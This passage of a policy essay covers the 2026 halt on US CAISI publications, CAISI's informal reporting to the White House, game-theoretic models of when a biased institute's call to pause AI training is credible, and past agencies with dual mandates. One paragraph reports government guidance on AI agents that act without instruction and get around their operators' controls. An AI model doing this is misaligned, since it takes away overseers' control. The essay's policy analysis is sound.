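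Rivalry inside the administration may also have contributed. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

In a letter dated 26 June and released on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI resume publishing "to the extent possible", which leaves room for classification (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who formally oversees CAISI, only received a copy. Budd argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI had shown the public where Chinese models are insecure and how they compare with American ones. This is largely an argument about competitiveness, and it would support a report on a flawed Chinese model more readily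 than a call for an American company to stop.

Five Democratic U.S. senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August 2026 to ask who evaluates models, who decides on restrictions, and what part CAISI plays. They also asked what standards apply, whether independent experts can take part, and how a company can appeal. Their questions suggest that even experienced senators could not tell who was in charge.

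Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the information about testing agreements, and the halt on reports. The President's AI action plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, as appropriate, to publish the results, but Khanna cited reports that CAISI had dropped this subject from its latest published evaluations. If so, the restrictions have also suppressed findings that the administration itself had asked for.

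The halt seems to have continued after the original explanation for it no longer applied. Agencies had finished the framework by early August, yet in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Congress may get more answers in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers in the incoming Democratic majorities have promised wide-ranging oversight of AI companies. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, whereas Khanna could only send a letter.

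### What CAISI still published

CAISI still publishes some research besides the Kimi K3 assessment. In October it issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on incidents in which AI agents, during training and evaluation, act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. Executive Gov reports that the guidance contains ten voluntary practices for developers. These include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notifying the government.

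The practices resemble a call for a pause, but on a much smaller scale. They apply only to developers that choose to follow them, and each developer judges for itself whether it has contained the agents.

In late October, Scale AI, which builds AI tests for governments and businesses, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could be used for either harmless or harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored about 67 per cent. Models usually still answered when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

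The government chose chemistry as the subject, but a private company ran the tests and announced the results. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said it was up to the government to analyze the results and decide policy. Research that began at CAISI can therefore still reach the public through a partner, although a company that hopes to build more tests for the government has its own reasons to be tactful. Neither October publication was a public warning from CAISI that a particular American model is too dangerous.

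### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, CNA relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's dismissal. On 8 November, the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

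The two reports may describe the same change, but neither gives the public much information. The informality is also a problem, because an informal request from a White House adviser may leave no record, and staff who want to keep their jobs may still treat it as an order. By contrast, if Lutnick orders CAISI to withhold a report, a congressional committee at least knows whom to question.

There is a good case for the move. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. The events of June support this. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the export controls took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, while advisers and business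 leaders with access to the President had more. A center that works near those advisers might be harder to ignore. Some people told the Associated Press that it might also get more money.

UK AISI is the best evidence that an institute can be close to government and still publish awkward findings. It has ties to the Prime Minister's office and to Britain's signals intelligence agency, and it helps shape what other parts of government do.

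Critics of the American arrangement fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. One specific reason for concern is that CAISI's officials would report to Cairncross, who helped stop its reports in June. UK AISI's staff also gained access to powerful people, but as far as is publicly known, they did not give those people the same control over publication. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The dismissal of a director over his former employer is hard to reconcile with that hope.

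The center's closeness to the White House probably makes a private warning more effective and a public one less likely. A private warning might be enough for some dangers. If a single American company were conducting a reckless training run, for example, the President could pressure it by phone. But a private warning would not be enough to get several companies to halt together.

Other officials now have more visible roles in AI policy than CAISI does. In early October Trump named the leaders of his Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's AI strategy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). According to Hindustan Times,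 it has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on subjects including AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. It will also consider whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches. The White House had confirmed by 8 November that Trump had formally established the force, so the report should be due by early March 2027. CAISI could supply much of the technical evidence for the report, but the force doesn't have to publish what CAISI contributes.

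The force has meanwhile turned to the voluntary safety accord that Trump and leading AI companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, had already asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing would play if companies set up their own evaluations or hired outsiders. Companies can limit these evaluators' access or dismiss them. A company can't dismiss CAISI, but CAISI can lose access to the company's models, and it now also needs the White House's permission to publish its findings.

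## What a pause call tells listeners when the caller has a stake

A pause call from CAISI can deserve attention even though critics could cite the center's duty to American industry to dismiss it. People often act on advice from interested parties. A patient knows that a surgeon earns more by operating and still takes the surgeon's opinion seriously, especially if the surgeon advises against the operation. Economists and political scientists have studied how far a listener should adjust for an adviser's interests, and under some conditions a biased adviser's warning deserves more belief than the same warning from a neutral one.

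### How much detail a biased adviser can convey

Most later work starts from the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows something a listener doesn't and sends her a message she can't check. She then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because the choice of message affects the adviser only through the listener's action.

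When the model is applied to a pause, the listener is Congress, and *t* is the strictness of the halt Congress would want if it knew everything CAISI knows. It runs from 0 (no halt) to 1 (the strictest halt), and Congress starts out thinking every value equally likely. CAISI knows *t* but, because of its duty to industry, would prefer a milder halt of *t* − *b*, where *b* measures its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the halt Congress imposes and the halt that side wanted.

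CAISI can't convey the exact value of *t*. If Congress believed its figures, CAISI would do better to report *t* − *b*. Congress would expect this and add *b* back, CAISI would lower its figures further, and the figures would soon be worthless. Rough categories can stay credible, because understating the danger by a whole category may produce a halt even milder than CAISI wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium (a pattern of talking and listening from which neither side gains by departing alone), the adviser reports only which of several intervals *t* lies in.

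When *t* falls exactly on the boundary between two categories, CAISI must be indifferent between them. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, works out what follows: each category has to be narrower by 4*b* than the milder one next to it. The widths must add up to 1 and each must be positive, so *N* categories are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so CAISI can use three categories but not four. The three categories run from 0 to 0.53, from 0.53 to 0.87 and from 0.87 to 1. Once the bias reaches 1/4, CAISI can't use even two categories, and listeners learn nothing from what it says.

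| Bias *b* | Most categories possible | Range of *t* in the mildest category | Share of Congress's expected loss that the advice removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 5 | 0 to 0.36 | 92% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 63% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0 to 0.90 | 27% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

Bias mainly makes the mild messages less precise. At a bias of 1/5, CAISI can still issue a fairly precise severe warning, which covers only the top tenth of the scale. Its other message covers everything else, from harmless to very dangerous.

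Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that communication can also fail for reasons unrelated to the size of the bias. There is always an equilibrium in which listeners ignore the adviser, even if both want the same thing. If everyone treats CAISI's announcements as noise, CAISI has no reason to word them carefully, and they become noise. Listeners also can't learn anything from an adviser who wants the same action whatever the facts are. An institute ordered to oppose every halt would be in that position, but CAISI isn't, because its national security duties give it reasons to want a halt once the danger is great enough.

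Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that a biased adviser with several things to report can sometimes rank them credibly, even though nobody would believe the separate scores. CAISI might therefore be believed if it said that a model's cyber capabilities were more worrying than its chemical ones. It would have more trouble convincing listeners that a Chinese model was more dangerous than an American one, because its bias isn't the same for both. The limit of 1/4 applies only to a single announcement. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Straight Talk* that longer exchanges can improve the outcome for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, so months of discussion between CAISI and a developer might convey information that a press release could not.

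### Calls against interest

A pause call is closer to a yes-or-no recommendation than to a score. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Calvert studied such recommendations and showed that a rational decision maker may do best to seek out biased advice, even when neutral advice is just as easy to get. In *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), Myers applied the idea to foreign policy and explained that biased advisers are useful because their unexpected recommendations alert a leader to harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

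*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) puts this into a simple model. Suppose a project's net benefit is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10. A neutral adviser recommends it whenever the benefit is positive, so his "no" implies an average benefit of −5 and his "yes" an average of +5. An adviser who privately gains 6 from the project recommends it unless the benefit is below −6. His "no" implies an average of −8, which is much worse news, but his "yes" implies an average of only +2.

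When an institute with a duty to industry advises against a training run, it is calling for a pause against its own interest, so the call is hard to explain as self-serving. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the call should change a listener's mind. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a real institute would call a pause.

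Suppose that 200 of 1,000 large training runs are dangerous and 800 are safe, so a listener initially puts the chance of danger in any one run at 20 per cent. A neutral institute calls a pause in 90 per cent of the dangerous cases and 10 per cent of the safe ones. That makes 180 justified calls and 80 false alarms, so after a call the chance of danger is 180 out of 260, or 69 per cent. The institute stays silent in 20 dangerous cases and 720 safe ones, so after silence the chance is 3 per cent.

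| Institute | Calls a pause if dangerous | Calls a pause if safe | Chance of danger after a call | Chance of danger after silence | Dangerous runs missed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% | 20 |
| Industry-minded | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% | 120 |
| Suspected of wanting to freeze rivals | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% | 20 |

Of the three institutes, the industry-minded one makes the most convincing pause calls, but listeners can take the least reassurance from its silence. A competitiveness mandate therefore weakens silence as evidence of safety more than it weakens a call against interest as evidence of danger. The industry-minded institute also misses 120 dangerous runs, six times as many as the neutral one, so although its warnings would be highly credible, listeners would seldom hear one when they needed it.

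Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how high the chance of disaster must be before the listener would stop a run. If every dangerous run would end in disaster, the chance of disaster is 69 per cent after a call from the neutral institute and 91 per cent after one from the industry-minded institute. A White House that won't act below 80 per cent would therefore ignore the first but act on the second, halting 80 dangerous runs instead of none. Calvert's argument for biased advice works in cases like this. A Congress that acts at 50 per cent would act on either call and do better with the neutral institute. A very cautious public that wants a halt at 10 per cent would want one even when the industry-minded institute made no call.

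Letterie and Swank considered a policymaker who favors a project but must persuade a skeptical parliament. An adviser who shares her leaning is best for her own decision. If parliament is skeptical enough, though, she should choose an adviser closer to its view, because it will discount her ally's approval. A White House that expects to have to reassure the public about a training run has the same reason to want evaluators less friendly to industry than it is.

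The strength of a call against interest also depends heavily on how often the institute raises false alarms. If the industry-minded institute called a pause in 10 per cent of safe cases, as the neutral one does, its call would raise listeners' estimate of the chance of danger to only 50 per cent. To be more convincing than the neutral institute, it must raise false alarms in fewer than about 4.4 per cent of safe cases. The harm a call does to the institute's interests makes the call more convincing only if it deters unjustified calls proportionally more than justified ones, which is plausible if the evidence is usually clearer when the danger is real.

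### When a pause would protect the caller's lead

A call for a pause can serve the interest of the leading country's institute, because a halt that everyone joins preserves the lead. An American institute that saw Chinese companies catching up could have a commercial reason to call for one whether or not the models were dangerous.

The last line of the table describes an institute that listeners suspect of this. It gives as many justified warnings as the neutral institute, but also 400 false alarms. Its call raises the chance of danger from 20 per cent to only 31 per cent, while its silence lowers it to 5 per cent, because an institute so eager for a halt would probably have called one if it had found anything.

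Two listeners can therefore start from the same belief, hear the same announcement from CAISI, and reasonably reach very different conclusions without either making a mistake in the arithmetic. An American who sees a government agency stopping American companies may treat it as a call against interest and put the chance of danger at 91 per cent. A Chinese developer who thinks the aim is to stop Chinese companies catching up may put it at 31 per cent.

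The credibility of a pause call depends partly on the terms of the pause. CAISI's mandate gives it most reason to prefer a halt that China joins, but that is also the kind that looks most self-serving to Beijing. The call would be easier to believe if the American government first halted its own companies, but the United States would then lose some of its lead each month it waited for China's answer.

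Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal. It works, as Sobel explains, only if it is harder to send for someone whose claim is false. An early halt may meet that condition, since a government that fears disaster loses less by stopping its companies than one that is bluffing. In a survey of cheap talk, Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information without costly signals. That may be true of everyday life, where interests often overlap, but talk alone is less likely to persuade a rival to give up its chance to catch up.

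A foreign government could also ask its own institute, which shares its interests but may never have tested the American model. Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader choosing between a friendly adviser with poor information and a more biased one with better information. The friend is not always the better choice, and in some cases the leader even dismisses the friend as the other adviser becomes more biased. By that reasoning, Chinese officials who distrusted CAISI might still want to read its test results closely.

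### Uncertain motives and repeated calls

The table's figures are for listeners who know what kind of institute is calling for a pause. A listener might instead think CAISI equally likely to be industry-minded or intent on freezing rivals. After a call, she should put the chance of danger at 39 per cent, not at 61, the midpoint of the table's 91 and 31. An institute intent on freezing rivals calls pauses much more often, so the call should raise her suspicion that CAISI is of that kind from 50 per cent to 87.

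Even slight suspicion of CAISI's motives weakens its pause call. If a listener thinks there is a one in ten chance that CAISI wants to freeze rivals and a nine in ten chance that it is industry-minded, the listener will put the chance of danger at 66 per cent after hearing the call, which is lower than if a neutral institute had made it.

Requiring institutes to disclose their interests may not always help listeners. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) finds that forced disclosure helps the decision maker in most cases but hurts her if the expert's bias is small and he is unlikely to know the facts. CAISI has access to unreleased models, so it is more likely than most advisers to know the facts, and its mission statement already discloses part of its bias. The harder problem is that listeners can't tell from the statement whether that bias favors or opposes a particular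 pause. CAISI's aim of guarding companies against foreign regulation is a reason to avoid halts, but its aim of preserving American dominance could be a reason to want one.

Real listeners seem to discount for bias, though perhaps less precisely than these calculations require. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, an expert recommended one of two actions to a decision maker, who could also choose neither. When decision makers knew that the expert favored one action, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and more often chose neither, largely as the theory predicts. The choice in that experiment was much simpler than judging a government agency's motives.

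An institute can earn trust over time by not calling pauses. If the listener who began with a 50 per cent suspicion sees CAISI stay silent on three separate runs, her suspicion falls to 9 per cent, and if it called a pause on the fourth, she would put the chance of danger at 67 per cent instead of 39. But this also gives an honest institute a reason to hold back a justified call now so that people will believe a later one.

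It is harder to earn trust by being right about a pause, because nobody can find out whether a halted run would have ended in disaster. A justified pause and an unnecessary one may look the same afterwards. Outsiders can more easily check smaller claims, such as test results. For example, anyone with the necessary skill can download Kimi K3 and repeat some of the tests that CAISI and UK AISI ran. A record of accurate measurements would show that CAISI's evaluators are competent and report results honestly, but not how CAISI decides when a result justifies a halt.

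### Reading an institute's silence

These models assume the adviser is free to speak. CAISI's superiors can overrule it, so its silence is harder to interpret. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) gives the example of a mission-minded agency under a political appointee with the opposite agenda.

Suppose the neutral institute's superiors let it publish only one in three of its calls, without regard to how dangerous the models are. The chance of danger after a published call stays at 69 per cent, because the superiors block the same share of justified calls and false alarms. But the chance of danger after silence rises from 3 per cent to 15. If the superiors block every call, listeners learn nothing from silence, and the chance stays at 20 per cent. CAISI's silence about American models since the White House halted its reports in June 2026 is probably close to this last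 case.

Superiors do more harm if they choose which calls to release, or order calls that the evaluators don't support. *Peddling Influence through Well Informed Intermediaries* (Li, 2007) models an expert whose information reaches the decision maker through an intermediary. In the model, a biased intermediary wants to seem objective, so he uses the expert's information selectively to advance his own agenda. If officials approved only findings about Chinese models, the published findings would mislead as a whole even if each one were accurate.

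Test results aren't pure cheap talk, however, since CAISI can support them with records of the tests. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that another branch of the theory assumes senders can withhold information but can't lie. Under that assumption, if CAISI wanted to show American models in the best light, it would publish its results on the safest. The safest of the remaining models would then look worse than they were, so CAISI would publish their results too, and so on until only the most dangerous were left. Listeners would therefore assume the worst of any model whose results CAISI withheld.

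This reasoning fails if listeners don't know which models CAISI has tested or why it hasn't published. Developer confidentiality, a security concern or a White House order could each explain why a safe model has no report. CAISI could make its silence more informative by publishing a list of the models it has tested, even without the results.

Other parts of the government have stronger powers than CAISI. In *A Model of Paternalism*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson gives the adviser in the basic cheap-talk model the power to ban. The listener expects the adviser to ban anything really bad, so she doesn't believe a very strong warning that comes without a ban. The adviser then has to ban things far more often than if she knew the facts. Hanson applied this to drug regulators in *Warning Labels as Cheap-Talk*, where consumers discount warnings if they suspect the regulators of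 lying.

CAISI can't ban anything, but the Commerce Department can issue export-control orders, and did so against two Anthropic models in June 2026. If CAISI called a model dangerous and Commerce didn't act, that would be weak evidence that CAISI had overstated the danger of further training, because export controls restrict who can have a technology, not whether its maker can continue developing it. Hanson also proves that when an adviser wants more of an activity than the listener does, both do better on average if the adviser can't ban it. This result isn't an argument against letting an institute halt developers, because developers usually want more training than an institute would recommend.

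An institute might also stay silent because it hasn't looked. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who divides his attention between several tasks. In their central case, the burden of his work depends only on his total effort, so he moves his hours to whichever task earns him more per hour. When an employer can't measure performance on an important task, rewarding the measurable ones draws effort away from it, and a fixed wage may be better. They give the example of teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores.

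CAISI can count its agreements, its completed evaluations and the standards it influences, but not the disasters it prevents. An evaluator who looks for an unfamiliar danger may have no results for several months, while a colleague who compares American and Chinese models can produce a chart that senior officials want. Civil servants mostly have fixed salaries, which should weaken the incentive to choose work with visible results, but they can still be rewarded with budgets, promotions and the goodwill of superiors.

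A pause call can be weaker evidence of danger when it comes from a neglectful institute than from one biased toward industry. Suppose a distracted institute calls a pause in 50 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it doesn't call a pause, the chance of danger is 12 per cent, about the same as for the industry-minded institute. If it does, the chance is only 56 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the industry-minded institute. A listener who knows only that CAISI rarely calls pauses can't tell whether it demands strong evidence or hasn't done enough testing, though its calls should carry much more weight in the first case.

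Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks whose results are easiest to measure to one person and the rest to another. For CAISI, this would mean separating the staff who track international competition from those who look for dangers, much as Congress eventually separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. They also point out that an employer can encourage a task by reducing the rewards for competing ones. Since nobody can reward CAISI for disasters that didn't happen, removing its duty to secure American dominance of standards may be more practical than adding a bonus for caution.

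### Why developers might ignore a call they believe

Even a fully credible call to pause might not stop anyone, because a developer that accepts the finding still has to decide whether stopping is in its own interest.

Suppose five developers are each carrying out one large training run, and all are certain that the runs are dangerous. Each run has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which every developer would lose 100. If all five continue, the chance of at least one disaster is 41 per cent. If one developer stops, that chance falls to 34 per cent and the developer's own expected loss falls by 6.6. If the other four have already stopped, the last developer reduces its expected loss by 10 by stopping too.

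Whether each developer stops depends on how much it gains from finishing its run. If it gains 5, it stops whatever the others do. If it gains 8, it stops only once at least two of the others have, so the developers are in an assurance game. If it gains 12, it continues whatever the others do, even though it doesn't doubt the finding. The developers are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains 12 but faces an expected loss of 41, and all of them would be better off if everyone stopped.

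Credibility matters most in the middle case, where continuing gains the developer 8. The expected savings from stopping are proportional to how likely developers think the danger is. Stopping the last run saves an expected 9.1 after the industry-minded institute's call, which outweighs the gain, but only 6.9 after the neutral institute's call, so the developer continues. With a gain of 12, no institute's call is enough to make stopping worthwhile. The gain may also grow once the others stop, because whoever continues could take the lead, as Anthropic warned in its June essay. That would turn some assurance games into prisoner's dilemmas.

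A game in Dean's slides shows how much talk can achieve when developers do want to stop together. Villagers each gain 1 from a hunt, but only if all of them take part. Each has a private cost of hunting, which may be slightly more than 1. If they don't talk first, nobody hunts. Each villager worries that someone else's cost is too high, so only those with low costs would risk it. That makes success even less likely, until they stay at home too. If the villagers instead announce "yes" or "no" first, and hunt only when everyone says yes, the hunt goes ahead about 62 per cent of the time with five villagers and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1.1.

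Developers could make the same kind of announcement in response to a pause call. But a villager whose cost is too high gains nothing by saying yes, because he gets nothing from a hunt he doesn't join, while a developer that plans to continue training gains a great deal if its promise persuades the others to stop. Sobel cites Robert Aumann's argument that nonbinding promises can fail even in a simple game where both players would prefer to cooperate. If each player wants the other to cooperate regardless of his own plans, he will promise to cooperate whatever he intends to do, so his promise gives the other player no information.

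## Agencies that promoted and policed the same industry

Congress and presidents have repeatedly given a single agency a dual mandate, a duty to both promote an industry and police it. CAISI must promote American industry but can't force developers to do anything, so it has only half of this mandate. The older agencies could compel the industries they oversaw, but for long periods they hesitated to. The usual remedy, taking away the promotional duty, has a mixed record.

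### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 put one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of making nuclear weapons, developing civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the regulation, describes this arrangement in *Governing Legislation*. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems the AEC was ready to accept.

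According to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that promoting and regulating it were jobs for different agencies. The supporters had good reason to agree, because a license from an agency the public distrusts does little to protect a power company from protests and lawsuits. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act that year without waiting for a disaster. The NRC opened in January 1975, and the development work went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

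The NRC (2014) has credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", though it is not a disinterested judge. The best evidence for the split comes from March 1979, when the NRC ordered five plants to shut down because a computer program had miscalculated how an earthquake would stress their pipes. The regulator halted part of its own country's industry because of a flawed analysis, although no pipe had failed. AI developers would be asked to accept something close to this in a call for a pause.

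Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident. It concluded that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived in the NRC, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC and kept its habits. After the accident, the NRC issued no new operating licenses for almost a year.

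The separation has lasted. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the breakup, ends in the early 1980s, when both successor agencies survived attempts to dismantle them. But politicians can restore promotional pressure without reuniting the agencies. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the President gave no cause.

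### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to improve royalty collection. A federal commission had accused the previous agency of losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in oil and gas royalties, according to *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan's study of the MMS and its breakup. The new agency collected the royalties, leased the seabed, issued drilling permits and inspected the rigs. The law required it to pursue the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources while protecting people and the environment, but gave it little guidance for when those aims conflicted.

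On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began a spill of more than four million barrels of oil. President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors. It also found that the government's desire for lease revenue and the industry's demand for quick permits had often pushed the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to favor development over safety.

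The MMS had tried under several administrations to make companies run a documented safety management system, but the industry objected, and the rule did not appear until five months after the explosion. A plan to collect more data on accidents was dropped when the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost, so no law required companies to report near misses. The MMS had also approved BP's decision to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the usual reference point on the seabed, although the commission identified a less risky alternative.

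These failures can occur without corrupt officials. The legal scholar Eric Biber argues that when an agency's goals conflict, it systematically does worse on the ones that are harder to measure, according to Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008). Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same problem in individual employees. The Minerals Management Service could report exactly how much it collected in royalties and when it issued permits, but not how many blowouts strict inspections had prevented.

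After the explosion, the Interior Department imposed a moratorium that shut down every deepwater drilling rig, including those with no connection to BP. A federal judge blocked the order in June 2010. The department issued a revised version in July and lifted it in October.

The department did itself lasting damage by the way it justified the moratorium. Its safety report implied that outside engineers had endorsed the halt, although they had reviewed only the report's technical recommendations. The engineers objected, and the judge called the statement misleading. Interior's inspector general later traced the false impression to White House edits to the report's summary. Political superiors can therefore distort expert advice to support a halt as well as to oppose one, and in this case the distortion gave the industry an argument in court.

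### Splitting the MMS, and putting it back together

A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS split up. By October 2011, one bureau leased the seabed, a second policed safety and a separate office collected the revenue. The national commission called this a significant improvement but thought it did not insulate the safety staff enough. It wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency within the department, funded by industry fees and led by a director with a fixed term of five or six years.

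Carrigan doubts that even the original split changed much. The revenue staff already worked in Colorado, far from the engineers and inspectors on the Gulf, so separating the two groups formalized a division that had existed since 1982. The leasing and safety staff had worked together before the split, and they continued to afterward. Their two new bureaus shared a computer system and a New Orleans office, and a task force identified 49 points at which they depended on each other. One official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a question.

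He also offers a different, political explanation for the failure. From 1982 to 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings in which offshore regulation was a substantial subject. Over the next 14 years, they testified at one. Presidents of both parties wanted more drilling, and by early 2010 so did the public. If this is why the MMS was lax, an agency responsible only for safety might have been lax too, since it would have faced the same politicians. The crisis changed public opinion only briefly. A month after the explosion, Gallup found that Americans preferred protecting the environment to developing energy by 16 percentage points, but by the following March they preferred development by nine.

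The safety bureau improved slowly. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) that the bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the disaster. In 2011 the bureau had made its environmental inspectors report to headquarters instead of to regional managers, so that concerns about production wouldn't outweigh theirs, but in 2015 it reversed this change without a clear explanation. According to *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021), by the Energy Workforce & Technology Council, which represents the industry, the bureau later carried out the GAO's recommendations, and the GAO removed the restructuring from its list of high-risk government programs in 2021, a decade after the split.

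On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the offshore leasing and safety bureaus, reversing the split that began in 2010, to form a Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that the root causes of the Deepwater Horizon disaster were mainly operational failures by companies, and that having two sets of managers and computer systems was wasteful. It also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. The department kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest, which was the principle behind the 2010 split, but no longer applied that principle to leasing and safety.

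Former investigators warned that the merger could weaken safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Democratic lawmakers asked the GAO to examine whether the merger was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety (Rep. Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). The administration was also proposing to cut the two bureaus' staff by 20 per cent. Salazar had created the firewall by a secretary's order, so Burgum needed only another order to remove it. The national commission had urged Congress to make Salazar's reorganization permanent for this reason.

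Burgum's complaint about duplication has some merit. Two agencies shared the offshore work before 1982, and a House committee blamed that arrangement for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Watt merged the functions to fix those problems. Salazar later separated them because of problems with the merger, and Burgum merged them again.

Scholars have explained why neither combining duties in one agency nor dividing them among several is stable. Lee (2019) examines the idea that each agency should have one core mission. An agency that already has several duties can put one first, but it will then pay selective attention to the rest. Congress can instead give each new problem to a different agency, but this also has drawbacks. Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that conflicting missions harm an agency's performance, but that separating them can be worse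 if the tasks need coordination. Coordination tends to matter most where confusion over priorities is most damaging. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* finds that staff in agencies with conflicting roles are less sure how their work serves the agency's goals, and that the classic remedies can cause neglect or failures of coordination.

### Rewording the FAA's mission

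The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to regulate air travel to promote both its development and its safety. The act also put the agency in charge of "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics", as Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* explains. In May 1996 a jet from the low-cost airline ValuJet caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña assured the public that the airline was safe. The FAA shut the airline down the following month, and Peña asked Congress to give the agency a single mission.

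Congress changed the law in October. It had told the FAA's administrator to treat "promoting, encouraging and developing" civil aeronautics as being in the public interest, and Congress deleted only "promoting." The U.S. Code (2011) keeps "encouraging and developing," though it makes safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce. Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*, a summary for voters, goes further and says that the act removed promotion of the industry and left the FAA responsible only for safety. The lawmakers who negotiated the final version wrote that they didn't intend to change the FAA's organization or functions, only to answer a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety.

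The reform was mostly about appearances from the start, and Congress kept pressing the FAA to work faster. In October 2018 President Trump signed a law that pushed the agency to let manufacturers do more of their own certification. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia less than four weeks later.

### Boeing employees doing the FAA's work

An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator certifies its design, which requires checking thousands of calculations and tests. The FAA has never had enough engineers for this, so it delegates. It used to select individual engineers at a manufacturer, who worked for the company but reported to the FAA on delegated matters. From 2009, a broader authorization let Boeing choose and manage a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50.

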